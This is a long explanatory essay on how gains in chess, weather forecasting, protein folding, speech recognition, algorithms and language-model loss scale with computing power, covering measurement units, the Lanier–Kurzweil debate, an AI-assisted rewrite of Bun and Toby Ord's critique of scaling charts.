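These are good reasons to believe that more computing power improves performance, but they don't show that it accounts for the full 242 points or third of a degree. An appendix to the study compares the changes from one observation to the next, which removes any shared trend. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase drops to 93 points, and computing power explains only 3 percent of the variation. The gain in Go holds up fairly well, at 209 points. BP's gain falls by half, to 22 percentage points. Among the weather forecasts, only the three-day ones still show a statistically significant effect. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is hard to pass because programmers need time to make use of a new machine. That is a fair defence, but the chess figure still rests mostly on the long-run trend.

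In the study's best-controlled experiment, on proteins, the group behind Rosetta@home, a project that borrows processing time from volunteers' computers, ran its existing method with more computing power and changed nothing else. According to the study's table, a tenfold increase in computing power added 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. (The text gives gains of 3 to 8 percent, which doesn't match the table.) Either way, the gain is smaller than the 6.7 points found when comparing different systems, probably because those systems also used different methods. Thompson makes a similar point about weather models, which forecasters have to keep redesigning to take advantage of faster machines. The gains in the first table are best read as the combined effect of more computing power and the methods people invented to exploit it.

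### How the curve depends on the unit

The Elo system rates players so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If $p$ is the share of the points that player A should take from player B, with a draw counting as half a point, then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

The left-hand side gives the odds. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred to one. Adding a fixed number of points therefore *multiplies* the odds by a fixed factor, which makes Elo a logarithmic scale, like photographers' stops. The gain of 242 points from a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by $10^{242/400}$, or about 4. In other words,

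$$\text{odds} \propto (\text{computing power})^{0.6}.$$

Data that show logarithmic returns in Elo points show a power law when the ratings are converted to odds of winning. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) made this conversion for programs that teach themselves Connect Four and Pentago. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), an earlier experiment by Jones found that ratings in the board game Hex rise with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, at the same rate on every board size. Those ratings also imply a power law in the odds of winning. Researchers have found power laws in the errors of language models as well.

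Here is what the chess estimate implies for a program that starts out level with some fixed opponent.

| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

The three columns describe the same games, but if computing power grows exponentially, the Elo lead grows in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points follows an S-curve towards 100 percent. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average, so their odds against a fixed opponent doubled about every three years. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also contrasts playing strength, which has no upper limit, with the win rate, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

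(The Go ratings need more care. Thompson and colleagues inferred each program's traditional rank from its opponents and handicaps, then converted the ranks to Elo with a table from the European Go Federation. The 400-point rule may not hold on that scale, so 246 points in Go need not multiply the odds by 4.)

The study does try a power law for chess, with an exponent of 0.05, but applies it to the Elo rating itself, which has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change the exponent without changing any predicted game result.

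On many performance measures, the shape of progress depends on how someone designed the scale. If a score only ranks systems, anyone can stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the ranking, which can turn a straight line into an exponential curve or make it flatten out. A claim about the shape of progress therefore needs a unit that people have some reason to care about.

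It isn't obvious that odds measure benefit in chess. The human champion Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at 2882, and the best program in 2021 was rated 3547, though the comparison is loose because programs now get their ratings from playing one another. By the Elo formula, the program would take about 98 percent of the points against him, and another tenfold increase in computing power would raise that to 99.5 percent. The cost of the computers used for chess peaked around Deep Blue's matches with Kasparov and then fell, which suggests that people were willing to pay a lot to beat the champion but much less to widen the margin.

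Degrees of temperature are a better unit, since they mean something apart from the forecasts. Even in degrees, though, it is unclear whether the returns to computing power are logarithmic or follow a power law. A tenfold increase in computing power takes a third of a degree off the three-day error if returns are logarithmic, and about 8 percent off it if they follow a power law. The logarithmic formula explains 94 percent of the variation in the error, and the power law explains 92 percent of the variation in the error's logarithm. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, and they are too close to show which formula is right. At the rate NOAA's computing power grew, the logarithmic formula implies that the error shrinks by 0.06 degrees a year. The power law implies that it shrinks by about 1.5 percent a year, roughly the pace at which steam turbines became more efficient. The logarithmic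 formula can't hold forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero.

Forecasts can also be measured by how many days ahead they reach a given accuracy. According to the regressions, making a four-day forecast as accurate as a three-day forecast used to be takes between 15 and 30 times as much computing power, an increase that took NOAA seven or eight years. Exponential growth in computing power has therefore extended forecasts almost linearly, by a bit more than one day per decade.

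### What the gains are worth in money

Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth 31.5 billion dollars a year to the American economy. That figure covers all forecasts together, so we can't use it to work out the value of another third of a degree of accuracy, which probably varies widely between users. A fruit grower deciding whether to protect an orchard from frost might pay well for it on a night close to freezing but nothing in July.

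According to the study, the average offshore oil well costs 650 million dollars, and without three-dimensional seismic maps about 30 to 35 percent of wells succeed. At a success rate of 30 percent, a company spends about 2.2 billion dollars on drilling for each find. If ten times the computing power really did add 43 percentage points to that rate, the cost per find would drop to 0.9 billion dollars, a saving of about 1.3 billion. The next tenfold increase could add at most 27 points, bringing the rate to 100 percent, and save at most another 0.24 billion. This calculation uses an unreliable estimate for a single company, BP, and counts only its savings, not the damage done by burning the oil. But it shows how a benefit can level off while the performance measure is still climbing in a straight line.

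The study cites a protein engineering market of $2.6 billion in 2021. That figure doesn't help here because it measures customer spending, and nothing connects that spending to points on the similarity scale.

If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much after about six and a half years, enough to improve forecasts by another third of a degree. If prices stop falling, each further third of a degree costs ten times as much as the one before. This is why Thompson and colleagues think the slowdown in chips will slow progress in many other fields. They expect that special-purpose chips and other innovations will often be unable to make up the difference.

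### Protein folding and weather since the arrival of learned methods

Both scientific tasks changed when neural networks took over from older methods. In protein folding, the change came early enough to appear in the 2022 study. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out. Between 2015 and 2021, scores in the study's small sample rose from 65 to 92, while computing power grew about 29,000-fold.

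Thompson told MIT News that the increase in computing power predicts these gains well, which would mean there was no break in the trend. However, two of the five points used to fit the trend line are versions of AlphaFold, so the line was bound to pass fairly close to them. In the Rosetta experiment, which is a better comparison, each tenfold increase in computing power added 0.3 points on the hardest proteins. At that rate, 29,000 times as much computing power would have added less than a point and a half. AlphaFold was therefore a very large break from what the older method could have done with the same resources.

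The break from the old trend is clearer in weather forecasting, because the new models need much less computing power to make a forecast. NOAA started using a set of them on 17 December 2025. ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that the main model uses up to 99.7 percent less computing power than its traditional counterpart. On the old trend line, a cut of that size would have made three-day temperature forecasts about 0.8 degrees worse. NOAA instead expects the new models to extend the useful range of its forecasts by as much as 18 to 24 hours, according to TechSpot.

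The best-documented case is hurricane forecasting. Alet, Andersson and colleagues tested a DeepMind model on storms from 2023 to 2025 (*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Nature, 2026). Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. ECMWF's forecasts were that accurate only up to about three and three-quarter days ahead, so the new model gives roughly 30 more hours of warning. Its three-day forecasts of wind speed were also nearly 4 knots more accurate than those of NOAA's specialised hurricane model. Each improvement is about as large as the progress forecasters had made in the previous ten years.

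The model did this with boxes about 28 kilometres wide, although forecasters had thought that predicting a hurricane's strength required much smaller ones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) calls it an open question why such large boxes are enough. Larger boxes require less computation, so the model can make a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip.

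The AI model has kept its lead in operational use. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that through early September the model's track forecasts beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center by as much as 30 percent at five days ahead. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as good as the official ones, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did better than both. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) describes how in October the model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would make landfall in the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

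AI weather models save less computing power than they appear to. Training takes far more energy than forecasting. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) estimates that DeepMind's earlier weather model GraphCast took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours to train, more than 99 percent of the energy it would use in a year of training and four forecasts a day. More importantly, the AI models still rely partly on computing done by physics-based models. They learn from those models' reconstructions of decades of past weather, and most need a similar reconstruction of current conditions to start each forecast. A NOAA scientist quoted by TechSpot credits much of the AI models' skill to that data.

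The learned models have moved weather forecasting well above its old trend line, but this does not make its growth exponential. Exponential growth would require a regular series of ever larger jumps, as in Kurzweil's chain of S-curves. Further improvement may follow. DeepMind's previous model had an average error of 335 kilometres at five days, so most of the improvement over ECMWF came with the model after it. *WeatherNext 3*, the successor to that second model, reports lower temperature errors at weather stations that were not in its training data. Two or three models over a few years are too few to fit a growth rate.

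Alet and colleagues also tried to measure benefit more directly, using relative economic value, which measures how much a forecast is worth to someone who can pay to avoid a larger loss. An example is a shopkeeper who can board up the windows for 100 dollars to prevent 100,000 dollars of damage. The scale runs from 0, for someone who knows only how often such storms occur on average, to 1, for someone with a perfect forecast. On this scale the DeepMind model is worth significantly more than ECMWF's forecasts at every ratio of cost to loss that they tested. Running it 1,000 times instead of 50 helps most when protection is cheap compared with the loss, because rare disasters show up only in a large set of forecasts. For the shopkeeper, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead are worth more than 50 made five days ahead, so twenty times the computing power gives at least two more days to prepare.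 But no amount of computing power can raise the value above 1.

People also want forecasts to be steady, not just accurate. Lowry says the Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials deciding on an evacuation can't act on a prediction that swings every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than any competitor, but its early forecasts shifted around far more than the official ones.

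## How fast software improves compared with hardware

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, Jaron Lanier argued that programmers wrote software hardly any better than before, even though computing speed per dollar doubled about every year and a half. He called this the "Great Shame" of computer science. He also described a "reverse Moore's Law", in which programs became slower and more bloated until they used up all the extra capacity of new hardware. Kurzweil replied that software was also improving exponentially, but with a longer doubling time.

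### The exchange between Lanier and Kurzweil

Lanier's main example was a program that let him search the files on his laptop by their contents. To answer quickly, it first had to read every file and build an index, which took about an hour on the laptop he had around 1990. Ten years later his laptop was much faster and had far more storage, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

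Lanier's Edge essay gives several reasons. The amount of data grows along with the hardware, and for many problems twice the data means much more than twice the work. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections that carry data off the disks, so the rest of the machine had to wait. Large programs also fill up with old "legacy" code that programmers must keep working around. Lanier called software brittle, saying it "breaks before it bends", because small incompatibilities between old and new parts can stop the whole program.

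Rough arithmetic suggests that the disk connection caused most of the delay in Lanier's example. At his rate, processors get about 100 times faster in ten years. If his files also grew 100-fold, and the work grew in proportion, indexing would still have taken an hour. Building an index is mostly sorting, and sorting 100 times as many items takes only slightly more than 100 times the work. That might add half an hour, but it doesn't explain the rest of the night. On the same assumptions, the new laptop had a processor 100 times as fast as the old one's and indexed about ten times as many files per hour, so indexing improved at half the exponential rate of the chip.

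In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil compared speech-recognition programs. In 1985, a $5,000 program could recognize 1,000 words, needed three hours of training on the user's voice, required pauses between words and made many mistakes. By the time he wrote, a $50 program could recognize 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could process continuous speech. He also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. His teams of three or four people could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year.

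In the speech example, the number of words per dollar rose 10,000-fold in about sixteen years, doubling every fourteen months. But this figure reflects progress in hardware as well as software, because the 50-dollar program could only run on a computer with far more memory and speed than any desktop computer had in 1985. The price of software also depends on how many customers share the cost of writing it. And a vocabulary 100 times larger isn't 100 times more useful to someone who mostly dictates ordinary letters.

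Kurzweil conceded a good part of Lanier's case when he estimated that software productivity doubles every six years. That is growth of 12 percent a year, compared with 100 percent for processors. At those rates, after 24 years programmers would be 16 times as productive and processors nearly 17 million times as cost-effective. Programs had become better and cheaper, as Kurzweil said, and Lanier himself had granted the progress in speech recognition and translation. But Lanier was right that this progress did not follow automatically from the chips. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he put the point more carefully, saying that computers get bigger and faster but it doesn't follow that computer science improves exponentially as well. Neither man had much data, since Lanier relied on one laptop and Kurzweil on one type of product and his memories of his own teams.

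### What a faster processor does for a large task

Lanier's point about scaling is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a program compares every file with every other file, so that the work grows with the square of the number of files, $n$. On a machine of speed $S$ the running time is

$$t = \frac{c\,n^2}{S},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the user is willing to wait only as long as before, $n$ can grow only with the square root of $S$. A machine 1,000 times faster can handle about 32 times as many files. The table gives the same calculation for other kinds of work, with speed doubling every year and a half as Lanier assumed.

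| Work grows with | Example | Largest task on a machine 1,000 times faster | Doubling time of task size |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | Reading each file once | 1,000 times larger | 1.5 years |
| $n^2$ | Comparing every pair of files | 32 times larger | 3 years |
| $n^3$ | Multiplying two square tables of numbers by the school method | 10 times larger | 4.5 years |
| $2^n$ | Trying every combination of $n$ yes-or-no choices | 10 choices more | none: growth is linear |

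The calculation assumes that programmers keep using the same method. A better algorithm (a step-by-step method for solving a problem) can move a task to a different row. Sorting a million items by comparing every pair takes about a trillion steps, whereas a good sorting method takes about 20 million. This 50,000-fold reduction matches the speedup from 23 years of faster chips at Lanier's rate.

His point about mismatched parts also has a standard formula, Amdahl's law, named after the American computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a share $p$ of a job gets $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

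$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 10 of which the computer spends waiting for a disk that never gets faster. A processor twice as fast cuts the total to 55 minutes, one ten times as fast to 19, and one 1,000 times as fast to just over 10. The first doubling of processor speed saves 45 minutes, while the tenth saves about five seconds. Even if processor speed grows exponentially, the job's overall speedup levels off and cannot exceed tenfold, because the 10 minutes of waiting remain.

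Programmers also deliberately choose slower code when it is easier to write. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* compares two ways of multiplying two large tables of numbers. An optimised library takes about 40 milliseconds. Three simple loops in Python, which a beginner could write, take more than two minutes, over 3,000 times as long. If a program runs once a week, the slow version may well be the sensible choice, since it takes very little time to write. Some of the bloat that Lanier complained about came from making it possible for more people to write more software.

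### How to measure progress in algorithms

Algorithmic progress has a natural unit: the computing power that a new method saves when it gives the same result as the old one.

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{computing power the old method needs}}{\text{computing power the new method needs}}$$

A software gain of 4 means that the same computer finishes in a quarter of the time. A chip four times as fast has the same effect, so software gains can be compared with hardware gains.

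Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used this unit in the broadest survey so far. (Thompson also led the study of chess, weather and oil.) They reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 families of algorithms, each a set of methods for one problem, such as sorting. They counted a new method as an improvement if it made the work grow more slowly as the problem gets larger, for example as $n \log n$ instead of $n^2$.

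About half of the families improved little or not at all. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because someone found a method whose work grows as a power of $n$ to replace one whose work grows exponentially. The typical rate of improvement depends on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Doubling time | Families that improved faster than hardware |
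|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand items | 6% | 12 years | 18% |
| 1 million items | 15% | 5 years | 30% |
| 1 billion items | 28% | just under 3 years | 43% |

Better algorithms help most with large amounts of data, which is where Lanier expected trouble. Someone with a thousand files gains much less from them than a company that indexes the web.

These yearly rates are averages over long periods with very few improvements. An algorithm family had only 1.44 improvements on average after its first algorithm. One problem in the survey is how to arrange records so that those looked up most often are the quickest to find. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 the computer scientist Donald Knuth reduced this to $n^2$, and two other researchers reached $n \log n$ for a version of the problem in the same year. Sherry and Thompson list no faster exact method since. This progress can be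 expressed as a yearly percentage, but it was not steady like the doubling of transistors.

The survey probably overstates progress in one respect, because the first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method that nobody would run on a large problem. But it leaves out approximate methods, which are often good enough in practice and may account for much of the recent progress. Sherry and Thompson also checked whether methods that look better on paper need so much extra work per step that they aren't faster in practice. Where they could count the steps, the gains were almost the same after including this extra work. Fast matrix multiplication is a well-known exception, because the methods that are best in theory need so much extra work that programmers don't use them.

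### Estimates for language models

For language models, which are programs like those behind ChatGPT that learn from huge amounts of text, researchers usually count the computing power used in training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between how much less computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability and how much more capable models become when trained with a fixed amount of computing power. The first measure is a ratio, so it can be compared with Moore's law. The second is in points on a capability scale, which raises the same problem of units as chess ratings.

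Estimates of the first kind vary widely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares old and new designs trained at small scale and extrapolates the results to larger scales. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares the test scores of 809 models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects earlier estimates, including one based on the prices companies charge to run open models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a faster rate across several benchmarks. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached a given level of capability with less training than any earlier model.

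| What the estimate covers | Computing power needed falls each year by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training small models, 2012–2023 | 1.3 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Training 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | Tadepalli |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2 | Tadepalli |
| Training, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 | Mertens and colleagues |
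| Training, several benchmarks | about 6 | *From AGI to ASI* |
| Training, record-setting models only | about 60 | MIRI |

A doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, is a factor of 1.4 a year. By all but the first of these estimates, software for language models has improved faster than that.

In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the gain from better software depended largely on the size of the training run. Most of the changes they tested each cut the computing power needed by less than half, at any scale. A large exception was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017 and whose advantage grew with scale. In their small experiments, it needed 8 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. They extrapolate that at the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023,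 switching from the LSTM to an early transformer cuts the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. A change in how developers divide a training budget between a larger model and more text also saved more at large scale. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

A single invention can look like steady exponential progress. Developers invented the transformer once, but they got a larger saving from it each year as they spent more on training. In a series of ever larger modern models, efficiency relative to the LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, while efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two. Some of what researchers have credited to software therefore comes from bigger budgets and better chips. A developer who stayed at small scale would have seen a gain of about 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, which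 is slower than Moore's law.

Their figure for large models is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of the models they extrapolate to, and small errors in the slope would change the result substantially. They also ran no experiments on the training text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who works on these estimates, suspects that better data accounts for most of the gains. Developers filter out poor text and train small models on the output of large ones. One early small model trained this way kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training cost, not counting the cost of training the original.

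Ho finds that published ranges for how fast language models become more efficient run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His own best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day. Tadepalli pools four estimates and gets 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The efficiency of language models seems to have grown quickly, but we can't tell from such data whether it has grown at a constant rate.

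The research effort behind this trend has also grown quickly. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so each doubling of research effort came with roughly one doubling of efficiency, compared with about five doublings of the transistor count in chips. For the best-scoring models, software savings have mattered less than spending. Mertens and colleagues found that shared improvements in method cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.5 over the period they studied, while the computing power used to train the best-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold.

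### Speech recognition

Speech recognition, Kurzweil's own example, has a long record of independent tests. The American standards agency NIST gives recordings to competing research groups and measures the errors in their programs' transcripts as a percentage of the words spoken. In its 1997 tests, the lowest error rate on one set of telephone conversations was about 35 percent, according to a table published by ISIP, a university speech-research group. On news broadcasts, where people speak clearly into good microphones, the lowest error rate that year was 16.2 percent. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest rate of 13.5 percent for 1998.

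NIST also ran a version of the 1998 test that limited programs' running time to ten times the length of the recording. The best error rate in that version was 16.1 percent. Without the limit, the best error rate was lower by about as much as it fell in one year of research, so computing power helped only modestly.

In 2010 the writer Robert Fortner wrote that speech recognition accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels", despite much faster computers. Econlib (2010), an economics website, took this as evidence against Kurzweil. A reader of the site pointed out that Fortner had chosen a curve that ended in 2002, while another curve on the same chart, for conversational speech, showed improvement until 2004. The first curve may have ended because NIST began a new series of tests, the *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, in April 2002. So "flat-lined" was too strong, but progress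 in those years was slow. As late as 2011, a conventional program built by Microsoft researchers still got about 27 percent of the words wrong on a set of telephone conversations.

The same researchers then replaced part of that program with a deep neural network, a system that learns its own rules from examples, and the error rate dropped to about 18 percent. By 2016, Microsoft's best system had an error rate of just under 6 percent on a standard set of telephone conversations, about level with professional transcribers. The error rate thus fell from 35 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2016, halving roughly every seven or eight years, though the comparison is loose because the recordings differ. At Moore's pace, transistor counts would have risen about 700-fold in those 19 years.

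The jump depended on hardware and data as well as software. Neural networks were decades old by then, and they became practical for speech when researchers had fast parallel chips and large collections of recordings. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that this is common. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, most of which nobody can try until computers are fast enough. If so, faster hardware makes better software possible, but nobody can predict when from a chart of chip speeds. Fortner's readers in 2010 could not have known that a large improvement was about a year away.

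For someone who corrects transcripts by hand, each halving of the error rate is worth less than the one before. Going from 35 errors per hundred words to 17 saves 18 corrections, while going from 6 to 3 saves only 3. But at some error rate people probably stop checking the transcript altogether, and reaching that rate may be worth more than all the earlier gains.

### Writing software with AI agents

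Kurzweil's six-year doubling time refers to the labour of writing programs, not to how efficiently they run. AI agents, meaning language models that can edit files and run commands on their own, have recently changed this labour a great deal. The best-documented case is Bun, a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software.

Sumner (2026) describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches certain memory errors before a program runs. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude worked at once, some translating and others looking for mistakes, while Sumner supervised. The job took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. That is roughly a hundredfold saving in human working time, which should take about 40 years at Kurzweil's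 rate. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the result is in use. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool.

Rewrites of this kind have a bad reputation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because other programmers keep adding features to the old version. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which left little time for that. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, in a comment Willison quotes, concludes that programming languages used to lock projects in and increasingly don't. This only partly weakens Lanier's argument about legacy code, because Sumner deliberately kept Bun's old structure and translated it file by file.

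The translation also showed some brittleness, introducing 19 known bugs that have since been fixed. Most were in lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, Rust removed a safety check from the finished program, as it is meant to, which also removed an action written inside the check.

The Bun rewrite was also an unusually suitable job because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the team already had a test suite with over a million checks that worked for either language. Most new software has neither. There is less evidence from ordinary development. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. That is two doublings in a year, but the figure comes from one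 project at a company that builds such agents, and it counts code written regardless of its value.

Amdahl's law applies to programmers' work as well as to processors. The time saved by speeding up one step is limited by how long that step takes. Sumner started translating the code on 3 May and merged the new version on 14 May. On 8 July, after 11 rounds of security review, it was still available only as a preview. Doing the translation twice as fast would have saved five and a half days out of at least 66.

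The new version's benefit to users was much smaller than the saving in labour. Bun ran 2 to 5 percent faster on most tests, and 128 bugs were fixed. One memory leak that used to consume 6.7 gigabytes after 2,000 runs now levelled off at 0.6, which matters a lot to anyone whose server kept crashing. Anthropic's coding tool started up in 464 milliseconds instead of 517. Otherwise, Sumner writes, "barely anyone noticed", which he counts as a success because his aim was to make Bun more stable.

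## How AI performance rises with computing power

OpenAI used about 70 times as much computing power to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 70 times as much again for GPT-4. Each model was clearly better than the one before it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who gives these figures in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), points out that 70 times the resources should visibly improve anything, and that a project that keeps needing such increases would normally be seen as going badly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the returns similarly but sees no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop. Ord and Altman differ mostly over how much each improvement is worth.

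### How researchers find a scaling law

A language model learns by predicting text. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model gets a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more likely next time. Researchers then measure the model's error on text it has never seen. The usual measure, called the loss, is

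$$L = -\,\text{average of } \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0.

To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of the same design with different numbers of parameters and amounts of text. The computing power needed to train each model is roughly proportional to the product of the two. They then plot loss against computing power with logarithmic scales on both axes. If the lowest losses at each level of computing power fall on a straight line, the relation is a power law whose exponent is the slope of the line. They can extend the line to forecast the loss of a model much larger than any they have trained.

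OpenAI researchers made this method famous with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For computing power $C$ they found

$$L \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Halving the loss therefore takes an increase in computing power of

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = 2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20} \approx 1{,}000{,}000.$$

A tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11 percent, and the 70-fold increase from one GPT model to the next cuts it by 19 percent. The loss falls slightly faster with increases in text or parameters. By Ord's rounded figures, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much text or 8,000 times as many parameters, provided that nothing else limits the model.

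Under a power law, exponential growth in computing power reduces the loss exponentially too, but at a slower rate. Ord cites an estimate that the computing power used for training grew fourfold a year. At that rate, the loss in the 2020 formula would fall by about 7 percent a year and halve every ten years. Better algorithms cut the computing power needed by another factor of three a year, which shortens the halving time to about five and a half years.

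DeepMind researchers revised the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they built. They found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their formula also has a constant:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of text. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can always guess the next word. DeepMind estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.34 and $\beta$ at about 0.28. If a developer divides the computing power $C$ well between parameters and text, these estimates imply that the removable part of the loss falls roughly as $C^{-0.15}$, so halving it takes around a hundred times as much computing power.

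Both papers describe pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since OpenAI released its o1 models in September 2024, developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers. They have also increased the computing power a model uses while answering, so that it can write out long chains of reasoning before it replies. Developers usually show the gains from these methods by plotting scores on mathematics or programming tests instead of loss.

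### Ord's objection to the charts

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used in training, and the other against the computing power used while answering. Accuracy rose in a fairly straight line on both charts, and OpenAI wrote in the caption that performance "smoothly improves".

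Ord objects that the horizontal axes are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each additional point of accuracy multiplies the computing power needed by the same factor. If going from 40 to 50 percent takes ten times the computing power, going from 40 to 70 percent takes a thousand times. Computer scientists generally regard a method that needs exponentially growing resources for steady gains as a failure. The crudest methods, such as trying every possible solution in turn, scale this way.

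A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model. But computing power used while answering is a new expense with every question, so a customer who wants another ten points pays ten times as much per question.

Ord also criticises the charts in the 2020 paper. Both axes are logarithmic, and each chart is cropped so that the line runs from one corner to the other, so the line's steepness on the page doesn't show how quickly the loss falls as resources grow. The resources vary over many orders of magnitude, while the loss covers only about half of one. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the computing power needed grows with the 20th power of accuracy. This is better than exponential growth, but computer scientists rarely meet powers higher than 3 in practice.

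Ord finds the Chinchilla results even worse because their curve bends away from a power law. The constant $E$, the part of the loss that no model can remove because language is unpredictable, offers a more optimistic explanation. The total loss has to flatten as it approaches $E$, even if the removable part keeps shrinking at the same percentage rate. Ord's definition of accuracy treats $E$ as a fault in the model.

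He argues that better algorithms cut the computing power needed at every point on the curve threefold each year but leave the curve just as steep. This is probably true of most improvements, but the transformer did make the curve less steep, since its advantage grew with scale in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

Ord concedes that progress over time is impressive, even though progress per unit of resources is not. He adds that the founders of the leading laboratories could see that there was room to spend much more, and that a system able to do much of the world's work would justify enormous costs. He also believes that a far more efficient design may exist, since people learn to think without reading the whole internet. If someone found it, using it in the data centres built for today's inefficient methods could produce a sudden jump in performance.

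### What a small drop in error can buy

The main reply to Ord is that loss is a poor measure of ability, partly because it is already a logarithm. With natural logarithms, a model with a loss of $L$ is as uncertain as someone choosing between $e^L$ equally likely tokens. A loss of 6 corresponds to about 400 options, and a loss of 3 to about 20. In Ord's example, a million-fold increase in computing power only halves the loss, but it also cuts the number of options about twentyfold.

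Loss is also an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them are easy to predict. Any competent model can guess that "United States of" will usually continue with "America". Far fewer tokens require following an argument or getting a sum right. A model can improve greatly on those while its average loss barely changes.

Small errors matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose a program has to get 100 steps right in a row and can't correct a mistake. If it goes wrong on 2 percent of steps, it finishes the task 13 percent of the time. At 1 percent it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at half a percent 61 percent. The longest task it completes half the time has about $0.7/e$ steps, where $e$ is the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

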